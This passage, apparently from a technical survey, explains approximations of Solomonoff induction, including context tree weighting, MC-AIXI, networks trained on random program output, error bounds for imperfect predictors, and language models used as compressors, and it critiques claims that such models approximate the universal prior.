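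Willems and colleagues mention a later version with no depth limit. Its loss per bit approaches the entropy of any stationary and ergodic source, which is roughly one whose statistics don't change over time and show up in any long enough sample. This version would eventually learn the 32-place rule, but it would still need enough data to fill billions of leaves.

Choosing different questions works much better. The tree can fork on any yes-or-no property of the past, and the recursion works as before, but somebody has to think of the right property and put it near the root. If the first fork is "was the bit 32 places back a 1?", the rule needs two leaves, and the mixture learns it within minutes on the story's first night.

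Rathmanner and Hutter call context tree weighting an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction. Like Solomonoff induction, it uses a prior that favours short descriptions, updates by exact Bayesian inference, and has a bound on excess loss relative to every hypothesis in its class. But it leaves out most of Solomonoff's hypotheses, and no theorem establishes whether the remaining ones suit the data. Using recent bits as contexts assumes that the recent past matters most, which is often a good assumption for text but a poor one for a picture sent row by row.

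### AIXI, and an agent that can run

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. In each cycle, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards, again with weights of 2^-length. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible course of events over a fixed number of cycles, weights each by its probability under the mixture, and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

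One test problem shows why this can favour gathering information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other gains 10, and listening loses 1 point but reports the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the apparently safe door loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, they are 97 per cent likely to be right, and opening that door gains 6.7 points on average. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore listen before it opens a door.

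No computer can run AIXI, because it uses a mixture over all programs. Searching through possible futures would also be infeasible: with 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations per cycle, there are about 5 × 10^21 courses of events over four cycles, even ignoring rewards. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces both the mixture and the search. Its agent, MC-AIXI, predicts with context tree weighting, using one tree for each bit of the observation and reward. The contexts include past actions, but the agent doesn't predict them.

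The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its own predictor, between 250 and 25,000 per move depending on the game. It favors actions that did well in earlier samples, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and finishes each sampled future with random moves. After each sample, it undoes the changes to its trees.

The researchers tested MC-AIXI on small games without telling it the rules. The table lists the experience and search it needed for a near-optimal score. (Rewards are on different scales in different games.)

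| Game | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
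| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

These are successes for a single program. In the poker game, the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or 0.056. MC-AIXI also matched or beat two rival learning agents in every game. It took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds to make each choice on a workstation of the time.

The amounts of experience needed are less impressive. Half a million moves is a lot for noughts and crosses, particularly against an opponent who plays at random. One likely reason is that a program could encode the board's mirror symmetry in one line, but a context tree keeps separate counts for a board and its mirror image, so the agent has to learn the same lesson twice.

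Most of the performance seems to have come from prediction. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with a simpler one that compared only first moves, the scores hardly changed in most games. The main exception was the extended tiger problem, where the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. The score in that game fell from 3.97 to -0.97.

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, food in its line of sight or within smelling distance, and the directions of visible ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Each cycle took 26 bits to encode and the contexts were about 96 bits long, so the agent's predictions depended on less than four cycles of history.

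Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it explore, mostly by random moves at first, because fully calculating the value of exploration would have taken too much computation.

Exploration is a problem for the ideal agent too. The bound on prediction error covers only the actions an agent takes, so it may never find out what other actions would have earned. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem that every deterministic agent, including AIXI, fails in some environments to get reliably close to the best possible performance, however long it runs. Their agent takes random actions at a fixed rate, and it predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling the environment. They prove that it comes as close to optimal as we like in the long run, provided its hypotheses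 include the true distribution of those rewards.

### Later uses

Later research on such agents mainly enlarged the class of models. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lists several extensions from 2012 to 2014 and calls a 2022 agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, the best approximation of AIXI up to then. That agent selects logical properties of the history to use as contexts. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), it did at least as well as two decision-tree methods on four simple problems, and its designers then applied it to controlling an epidemic. It selected its properties only once, at the start, and the 2023 paper adapts it to take in new knowledge while it runs.

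Context tree weighting is now useful for measurement because it gives exact answers for a known class. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with context tree weighting on data from random trees. *bacontrees* (2026), an R package, allows other priors over trees and reproduces the original method's probabilities exactly as a special case. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) builds a context tree from one block of data, freezes it, and uses it to score another block.

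*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) also freezes its trees and uses them to evaluate computer-generated text. Its contexts are 20 bits long, or two and a half characters of plain English text. That is enough to learn that "e" often follows "th", but not to connect a pronoun with a name in the previous sentence.

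## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

Context tree weighting can average over its whole class because a recursion exploits the shape of the trees. Nobody knows of such a recursion for programs, but sampling from a mixture over programs is easy. It only requires choosing a program at random, running it and keeping the output. A neural network that learns to predict many such outputs approaches the mixture's predictions without anyone computing the mixture.

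### How training produces a Bayesian predictor

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one for this purpose, we pick a source at random according to the prior, let it produce a sequence, and adjust the parameters slightly to lower the network's log loss on that sequence. We repeat this millions of times with new sources, and never include the source's identity in the network's input.

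Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten, and half from a coin that gives a 1 one time in ten. Of the sequences that start with a 1, nine tenths come from the first coin, so the next bit is a 1 with frequency 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Average log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the actual frequency, so training moves the network's forecast after a 1 towards 0.82. The forecast moves towards 0.89 after 11 and towards 0.5 after 10. Nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network, but the rule gives the same numbers for an equal mixture of the two coins.

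The general argument takes one line. For any predictor,

average log loss on the training sequences = entropy of the mixture + KL divergence between the mixture and the predictor

Training can't change the first term. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture does.

After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, but it can still adapt its forecasts to a new sequence because it takes the whole sequence so far as input. This is amortised prediction, in which the heavy computation for inference happens once, during training, and each later forecast needs relatively little.

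*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests of the argument. Networks trained on coins with random biases matched the exact Bayesian forecasts, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coins' bias changed at unannounced times, and the networks' total log loss over 256 tosses came within roughly 0.014 bits of the exact algorithm's.

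Amortising a more complicated calculation can reduce accuracy. One network learned to estimate a strong chess engine's evaluations without searching ahead as the engine does. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, while the engine solved 99.8 per cent when given a twentieth of a second per move.

### A universal machine as a source of training data

Grau-Moya and colleagues used this method to approximate Solomonoff induction. Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a tape of 200 cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the current number. The numbers run from 0 to 16, then wrap around to 0. The machine draws each new instruction at random when it needs one, and stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols.

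The program `+[.+]`, for example, raises the first cell to 1, then prints and raises it until it returns to 0, so its output is the numbers from 1 to 16. Five random instructions form this program with probability 1 in 16,807 (7^5), which makes it a 14-bit hypothesis. A predictor that gave all 17 symbols equal probability would have a log loss of 65 bits on the same output.

Some programs stop printing early. The researchers left the missing symbols out of the log loss, so their networks should approach Solomonoff's rescaled predictor. Raising the limits on program length, running time and output can bring the mixture arbitrarily close to the full version, but the networks would still have to approximate the larger mixture well.

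Only about 1 in 5,000 random programs printed anything irregular, so Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the instructions in the interesting programs and drew new programs from it. This raised the share of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that, under mild conditions, this method still gives a universal predictor as long as every program has some chance of being drawn. They had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data when they published.

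The experiments covered five network designs in three sizes each. The two that matter most here are the LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a running summary forward, and the transformer, which looks back over all the earlier symbols at every step. The largest LSTM had three layers of 128 units and the largest transformer had six layers of width 256, both tiny by current standards. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols.

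| Data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees, up to depth 24 | Context tree weighting, the exact optimum | The largest transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 formal-language tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | The correct answers | The largest transformer is clearly the best |
| Output of random BrainPhoque programs | An upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss | Every network beats the bound |

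The first result is the strongest, because the optimum is known and the networks' forecasts match it almost perfectly, even on single sequences. The third is much harder to interpret. Its bound is based on the length of the program that printed each sequence, after removing obviously useless instructions, and leaves out all the other programs that print the same sequence. No predictor can beat the generating mixture on average, so the networks' success against the bound shows mainly that the bound is loose, and it remains unknown how close they came to the ideal.

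Networks trained only on program output also did better than uniform guessing on the other two kinds of data, so some of what they learned was useful there. Transformers did best on the formal-language tasks, although the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs did best on the context trees, a test for which the researchers retrained the networks on a two-symbol version of the machine.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions worsened rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other designs. The LSTMs performed best. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformers' position encoding, since training never included such large position numbers. Context tree weighting does not have this problem. A network can therefore match the exact predictor on data like its training data without having learned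 the general rule.

Nor does amortisation escape the limit that secure generators would set, since training a network and running it are both feasible computations.

### Better random data

A network can learn from random data if the data is processed first. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) points out that processing a random string can add structure to it, though not information. If we pass a string of random characters through a network with random parameters, some characters become more frequent and some pieces recur.

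Bloem trained transformers on such strings and tested them, without further training, on six simple kinds of data. The transformers predicted all six better than chance, and larger ones did better. On some kinds they also beat a much simpler predictor, which counts what has followed the last few characters, but on others the simpler predictor did better. In separate tests, networks trained first on random strings and then on real data, including English and computer code, learned the real data faster and ended up predicting it better than networks trained only on the real data.

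Choosing random programs in a fixed way may waste most of the training. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks together, using a machine similar to BrainPhoque. One proposes programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first network earns more reward when the parameter update from a new sequence closely matches the direction in which the second network's parameters have recently been changing. Sequences the second network has already mastered produce almost no update, and updates from pure noise point in no consistent direction, so neither earns much reward. Rewarding the first network for output that is hard to predict would fail, because it could simply add random bytes.

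The second network never trained on natural data, yet its log loss on text, images, speech and melodies fell steadily as the researchers used more computation to train it. When they drew programs from a fixed universal prior instead, the loss fell much more slowly. This fits the earlier finding that nearly all random programs are dull. But some knowledge of the real world did influence the training, because the researchers used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

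In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to carry out random programs step by step. It then correctly ran programs that people had written, including binary multiplication, using a scheme that keeps long calculations within its limited input. Running a given program is easier than prediction, which requires working out which program produced the data.

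*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments the program generator supplies the structure, while the network merely undergoes ordinary optimisation. That is true, but every Bayesian predictor needs a source for its prior. If training reached the optimum, the network's forecasts would equal the mixture's, regardless of how the network came to produce them. The objection is stronger when training falls short of the optimum, because the network's forecasts may then be close to the mixture's on average but far from them on particular sources.

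### How a small gap can hide a large error

Genewein and colleagues write a network's loss on a source as the sum of the source's entropy, the ideal mixture's excess loss, and the KL divergence between the mixture and the network. This equation is correct on average over sources drawn from the prior, but it can fail for an individual source because the divergence is averaged over sequences the mixture produces, and almost none of these come from a rare source.

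The review lists bounds for imperfect networks as an open problem. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, now provide some. Let η be the KL divergence between the mixture and the network, in bits over the whole sequence, and let w be the prior weight of the source μ. They prove that

total expected squared error on μ ≤ 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

Here the errors on 0 and on 1 count separately. Under the universal prior, w is about 2^-K(μ), so the error is at most of order K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ). The first term comes from Solomonoff's theorem, and the second comes from imperfect training.

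If η = 0.001 and K(μ) = 30, the ideal mixture's total squared error, counted this way, is at most about 21. The penalty term is 0.001 × 2^30, or about 1.07 million, up to constants. It can be this large because the source has a weight of only about one in a billion, so an error of a million adds only about 0.001 to the average over all sources.

A 30-bit source is fairly simple, since it corresponds to fewer than eleven BrainPhoque instructions. Yet it would have only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing among 64 million training sequences.

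A network trained on the output of a universal machine might come within 0.014 bits of the mixture, as the networks did on the switching coins. Its total squared error over 256 predictions can't exceed 512, however badly it predicts. With a gap of 0.014 bits, Li and Teng's bound is below 512 only for sources of up to about 14 bits, the length of the program that counts to 16. For longer programs, the small average gap therefore guarantees nothing about the individual source.

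### The rare-prefix construction

This upper bound is weak, but no proof can improve it by more than a constant factor. Li and Teng show this by constructing a predictor that is nearly perfect on average but very poor on one source.

Suppose a source prints a 30-bit opening, to which the mixture assigns a low probability, q = 2^-30, and then prints zeros forever. A copy of the mixture makes the same forecasts, with one exception. For the first N bits after this opening, as long as every bit since the opening has been zero, the copy gives the next bit a probability of one half.

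Each altered forecast adds at most 1 bit of divergence, and only on sequences with a total probability of at most q, so N altered forecasts add at most N × q bits in total. To keep this total within η = 0.001, we can alter N = η/q, or about 1.07 million, forecasts. But the source is certain to reach all of them. Each has a squared error of 1/4 on the zero and 1/4 on the one, so the total squared error is about 537,000. The copy also loses more than a million bits on a million zeros in a row.

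To prove that the bound is tight for infinitely many sources, Li and Teng need openings whose probability is as low as 2^-K(μ), up to a constant. They use openings that encode their own length, with m ones, a zero, and m more bits, as in 1110101. For each m, at least one of these openings has no description shorter than m bits. If they used arbitrary incompressible strings instead, a program for such a string might also have to specify where the string ends. This would make K(μ) slightly larger, so the error would fall short of η × 2^K(μ) by a growing factor.

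After its opening, this source looks as simple as any source could. After a few dozen zeros, a person would predict more, and so does the ideal mixture. The source is rare only because of its opening, but that rarity removes almost all the training pressure to predict it correctly. The same could happen with any simple regularity that appears in an unusual setting.

The theorem doesn't show that training produces such faults. A real network uses the same parameters after every opening, so one that has learned to continue a run of zeros will probably do so after an unfamiliar opening too. But a low average log loss doesn't establish that it will. To establish that, one would have to test the network on such sequences or understand how it calculates its forecasts.

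### Good averages and shifted sources

If we draw the test sources from the same prior as the training sources, the imperfection hardly matters. Li and Teng prove that the network's total squared error then exceeds the mixture's by at most ln 2 × η on average, or 0.0007 in the example. This average includes the bad source, which contributes 0.0005 (its error of 537,000 multiplied by its weight of 2^-30).

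The proof uses the fact that a network's squared error, averaged over the sources according to their probability given the data, exceeds the mixture's by the squared distance between the two forecasts. Suppose two sources are equally probable given the data, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the next bit being 1. The mixture forecasts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.16 against either source. A network that forecasts 0.6 has squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The increase is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 difference between the forecasts. The same holds at every step, so a network that stays close to the mixture has only a slightly larger average error, even if its errors on individual sources are large.

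Most real uses lie between these two cases, because people apply a network to sources that are more or less common than they were in training. Li and Teng's third result covers shifts in which no source becomes more than C times as probable as before. The average excess error, compared with an ideal mixture that uses the new probabilities, is at most

ln 2 × (√(log2 C) + √(C × η))²

The table gives this bound for η = 0.001, next to the bound for a perfectly trained network.

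| Largest increase in any source's probability, C | Bound with perfect training | Bound with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 900 |
| 2^30 | 21 | 750,000 |

The imperfect network's bound is within a factor of two of the perfect network's up to a shift of about 1/η, and beyond that it grows almost in proportion to C. If a family of sources makes up a thousandth of the training data and the network is tested only on that family, C is 1,000 and the bound is 12. The bound depends on the whole family's share of the training data, so each member can be extremely rare. But it again applies only to the average over the family, and the network may still predict an individual member badly.

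This suggests adding families known to be important to the training data. If they make up 1 per cent of it, C is 100 and the bound is about 6, however rare they were before. The network must still come within 0.001 bits of the new mixture, and somebody has to know in advance which families to include. People facing an unfamiliar phenomenon may not know which to include, although they have the greatest need to learn from little data.

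The choice of universal machine also becomes more important. Suppose two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, and we train a network on one and test it on sources drawn from the other's prior. Besides the c bits or so that even an ideal predictor can lose, the bound then contains a penalty of order 4^c × η. With c = 20 and η = 0.001, that is about a billion. (The lengths account for a factor of 2^c, and rescaling each machine's weights to sum to 1 can contribute as much again.)

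### Finite training and other objectives

So far η has been given, but a network learns from a finite number of sequences. It might assign zero probability to an event missing from them, which would make its KL divergence from the mixture infinite. Li and Teng therefore switch to squared error, and show that the part of the gap due to finite data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

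This guarantee is weak because the rate in the proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all sequences of 30 bits are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^-30, so the guarantee is useful only after more than 2^60 (about 10^18) training sequences. Networks may need far fewer, because they can generalise from one sequence to similar ones, which the proof doesn't take into account.

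Another option is to change the training objective. Li and Teng consider minimising the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which gives more weight to a few very large losses. The penalty term then becomes the square root of η/w. If the network comes within 0.001 of the best possible score on the new objective, the penalty for the 30-bit source falls from about a million to about a thousand. But the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and the best predictor under the new objective is generally no longer the Bayesian mixture.

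## Language models as general compressors

The networks in the previous section learned from the output of random programs. Large language models are also trained to minimize log loss, but they learn from text written by people. Some researchers think these models approximate Solomonoff induction too, and cite how well they compress data unlike anything in their training.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. If the model gives "mat" a probability of one half after "the cat sat on the", that word adds 1 bit to the compressed file. Storing the word and the space before it as ordinary characters takes 32 bits.

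The encoder can write much of the file before it has read the whole text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) show this with the string AIXI in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The model gives the first A a probability of 0.45, which narrows the interval to 0–0.45. This interval lies entirely below 0.5, so the encoder can already write a 0. The next letter narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36, which lies on both sides of 0.25, so the encoder must read more letters before it can write the next bit.

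### Pictures and speech through a model of text

Delétang and colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models, described in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2, all trained mainly on text. The test data were a billion bytes each of English Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. The models processed the data in chunks of 2,048 bytes and kept nothing from one chunk to the next.

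The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the compressor itself. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio, and gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors. All four compressed the whole file at once, which mostly helps them.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Speech | Images | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
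| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 228.2 | 215.8 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 23.1 | 53.4 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, the text model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it had to adapt to each piece using the bytes it had already processed, presumably by picking up regularities such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The compression rate improved as the model processed more of a piece.

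Training on text doesn't automatically give a model this ability. The small transformer, trained on only 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. A byte to which a model gives a probability of 2^-16 takes 16 bits to encode, twice its original length, and a model trained only on English will often give probabilities this low to the bytes of a photograph.

Much stronger models have since replaced Chinchilla and Llama 2, so these percentages are out of date. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a lower log loss means a smaller file, so models that predict the same data better would lower the percentages.

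### Counting the model

The decoder also needs the model, so the compressed size should include the model's parameters. At two bytes each, the largest Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 billion bytes, which brings the total for a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 14,008 per cent of the original size. If the rates in the table held for any amount of text, this model would have to compress about 950 billion bytes before its savings over LZMA2 matched the size of its parameters. The version with a billion parameters compresses Wikipedia to 11.3 per cent, excluding the parameters, and would reach that point after about 17 billion bytes. Including the parameters raises the small transformer's figure only from 17.0 to 17.7 per cent, which still beats LZMA2.

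Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size depends on the amount of data being compressed. Beyond that size, storing extra parameters takes more space than they save by compressing the data better. A Bayesian mixture makes the same tradeoff by giving longer programs less weight.

The encoder can avoid sending the parameters by training the network as it encodes. It starts with an untrained network, encodes a stretch of data with it, trains it on that stretch, and then repeats this with the next one. The decoder recovers each stretch and repeats the same training, so it always has the same network. The total size is then the log loss plus a training script of perhaps a few thousand bytes. In Solomonoff's terms, the script is a short program that takes a long time to run. Both sides have to do all the training, which is very slow for a large model, but this method gives a much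 better upper bound on the complexity of the data.

### From good compression to Solomonoff induction

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than any other existing method of predicting sequences. They don't claim to prove it.

Their main evidence is that neural networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if they have unlimited precision or size. One construction from 1992 uses 1,058 artificial neurons to simulate a universal Turing machine. They also cite research suggesting that a large network with random parameters already contains smaller networks that can learn a task almost as well as the whole. Training might then find the useful ones and give them more weight, much as a mixture gives more weight to its better hypotheses.

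But a network that can imitate every program doesn't necessarily average over them. Young and Witbrock suggest that averaging the parameters of many networks might do this, though averaging parameters can give a different result from averaging outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn. It returns the input unchanged when both parameters are 1, and also when both are -1. Averaging these parameters gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network always returns zero.

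Young and Witbrock also discuss evidence against their hypothesis. Transformers have trouble with tasks that need a growing memory, and those trained on random programs did badly on sequences longer than their training sequences. They therefore consider a weaker hypothesis, that transformers behave like mixtures over simpler machines with a fixed amount of memory.

Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove the connection in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. For a string x, they build a program that prints x. The program contains the language model, the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed with which the model continues the text after x. They then build the model into the universal machine, so the model's parameters no longer add to the program's length. Adding up 2^-length over all possible seeds gives a quantity we can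 call A(x).

These programs are only some of those that print x on the new machine, so A(x) is at most M(x). Training lowers the model's log loss, which shortens the arithmetic code and raises A(x). This result, the first theorem, gives a lower bound on M but not the size of the gap between them.

The second theorem concerns the next token. Wan and Mei calculate that the predictions obtained from A are proportional to the language model's own predictions, which is unsurprising, since they constructed A from that model. To conclude that the model approximates Solomonoff induction, they also need A's predictions to be close to M's. They assert this for a "sufficiently trained" model, but the fact that A is smaller than M does not imply it. (Their formula also adds two unnecessary bits for every token. This cancels when we compare possible next tokens, but after 1,000 tokens it makes A smaller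 by a factor of 2^2000.)

We can test the argument by replacing the language model with Laplace's rule, which only counts ones and zeros. The rule also supplies probabilities for an arithmetic code, and we can build it into a universal machine in the same way. The resulting A is again at most M, and its predictions agree with those of the rule. Yet on 101010... the rule's probability for the correct next bit stays near one half however long the sequence gets, while M's gets close to one. The construction therefore can't show that a predictor is close to M.

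Dominance guarantees that M's total log loss exceeds the language model's by at most the length of a program for that model. For the largest Chinchilla, a program that lists the parameters is about 1.1 trillion bits long. M would therefore eventually do about as well as Chinchilla or better, but the guarantee does not limit how much worse Chinchilla could do than M.

Wan and Mei also use their theory to recommend prompt examples whose correct labels have low probability under the model. In twelve comparisons, covering four models and three text-classification tasks, these examples always led to higher accuracy than ones the model already predicted well, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. Wan and Mei didn't compare either choice with random examples, and people could recommend hard examples for reasons unrelated to Solomonoff induction. The result may be useful, but it is weak evidence for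 the theory.

### When does "approximate" mean something?

Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction if we may choose the machine and the limits on its programs. For example, we could build a machine like the earlier Shakespeare machine, on which a program starting with a 1 always predicts rain and every other program needs a million zeros in front. If we then limit Solomonoff induction to programs of fewer than a million bits, it always predicts rain.

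Wan and Mei's proof relies on a machine of this kind. When a program starts with a special prefix, the machine passes the rest of it to the language model, and it runs all other programs as before. Each new model gets its own machine, so the standard changes with the model it is supposed to measure.

Sterkenburg accepts that Solomonoff induction with limits on time and length approaches the full version as we raise the limits. But this describes a series of predictors, and a single language model could belong to infinitely many such series. He also allows that the theory may have inspired some researchers, but he thinks its advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Any reason for preferring one approximation to another would be a reason for making particular assumptions about the data, and he thinks researchers should examine those assumptions directly.

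Researchers can avoid the objection by fixing the machine before they look at the predictor. The experiments with random programs did this with a machine of seven instructions chosen in advance. Li and Teng's bounds then use the gap in bits between the network and the mixture. A comparable claim about a language model would specify a machine or a class of sources, and give either a measured gap or the rate at which it shrinks as the model grows. It would also need to exclude some sequences, because Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence on which the model falls further and further behind M.

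We can sometimes put a lower bound on the gap. The 74-byte sequence from the *KoLMogorov Test* took 416 bits to encode with a language model's probabilities and 320 bits as a program in a special-purpose language. On a universal machine that runs this language directly, M's loss is at most about 320 bits, so the model's loss was at least about 96 bits higher. The gap may be larger, since a shorter program may exist.

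Young and Witbrock's comparison between methods is easier to test. Suppose one predictor has a total log loss of 900 bits on a file and another has 1,000. We don't know M's loss, but if it is at most 900 bits, the first predictor is 100 bits closer to it. So if "closer" refers to log loss, we can rank methods by how well they compress any file on which none of them beats M. This makes the hypothesis meaningful, but the ranking depends only on the compressed sizes.

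### Why random networks favour simple functions

Other research studies what a neural network computes before it is trained. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and we draw its two weights and the constant at random between -1 and 1.

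There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, one for each way to assign a 0 or 1 to the four input combinations. With a single perceptron, the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", together come up 54 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if all 16 functions were equally likely. The function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 comes up 2 per cent of the time, and xor never does, because no single perceptron can compute it.

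*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes the same kind of count for a perceptron with seven inputs and 3 bits for each parameter. The researchers went through all 2^24 parameter settings, about 17 million, and recorded how often each function appeared. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and almost none of them can appear.

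*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* extends the question to networks with several layers. According to Sterkenburg, the researchers drew the parameters at random, recorded which Boolean function the network computed, and wrote its outputs as a string. They measured the string's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated pieces. The probability of a function was roughly 2^-complexity, so a function 20 bits simpler than another was about a million times more likely to appear. Different ways of drawing the parameters gave similar results.

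This is a strong preference, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. If there are about 2^100 functions with a complexity of 100 bits and each has a probability of about 2^-100, together they are about as likely as the 2^20 functions with a complexity of 20 bits. Choosing a function by tossing a coin for each output would almost never produce a simple one.

Training then favours functions that fit the data. The researchers changed the initial preference by adjusting the networks' design, and estimated how well different kinds of functions fit the training examples. They then used Bayes' rule to predict accurately which functions the trained networks would compute. They attribute the networks' success to the match between the initial preference and the structure of the data. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic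 simplicity* that training itself also moves towards simplicity in networks whose parameters have only two possible values.

These results go further than the claim that networks can represent any program, because they concern which functions networks actually compute. But the Lempel-Ziv measure captures only some kinds of simplicity. By this measure, for example, the binary digits of π are almost incompressible, even though a short program can generate them. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to treat this preference for simplicity as a stand-in for the universal prior. It is a particular assumption about data, and researchers still have to find out where it holds. The experiments also used networks much simpler than a language model.

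### Two meanings of simplicity

Program length is one measure of a model's simplicity. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses another. It studies models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two measures. For n independent observations from a source that meets Watanabe's conditions, they prove that

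-log M(data) ≤ n × L + λ × log n - (m - 1) × log log n + a bounded term

Here L is the average log loss of the best parameter setting. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the predictions get worse as we move away from the set of best settings, and the whole number m describes the shape of that set. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1. For a coin with one unknown bias, the bound therefore adds half of log n, the same as the extra log loss we found earlier for learning the bias with Laplace's rule.

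Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and gives a 1 the probability 1/2 + ab/4. If the coin is fair, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. Because so many settings are correct, λ is only 1/2, and m is 2. A model with redundant parameters behaves like a simpler one in this respect. After a million tosses, the λ and m terms come to about 6 bits, compared with 20 bits for an ordinary model with two parameters.

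The proof builds a single machine that approximates Bayesian averaging over all the parameter settings. The machine picks parameters at random and, before observation t, refines them until the remaining imprecision can change the log loss by at most 1/t² nats. These changes add up to at most π²/6 nats, so the machine's total loss stays within about 2.4 bits of exact averaging, however long the data run. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds this machine's by at most the length of the machine's description.

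The theorem uses the same machine for every amount of data and gives a rate, so it has the kind of content that Sterkenburg asks for. But it gives an upper bound on M's loss, and doesn't show that a trained network comes close to M, or even that ordinary training matches Bayesian averaging. Language also doesn't consist of independent observations.

### Ranking a language model's guesses

We can use a language model to write hypotheses and weigh them separately, instead of treating it as the whole predictor. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4 on small coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that illustrate a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

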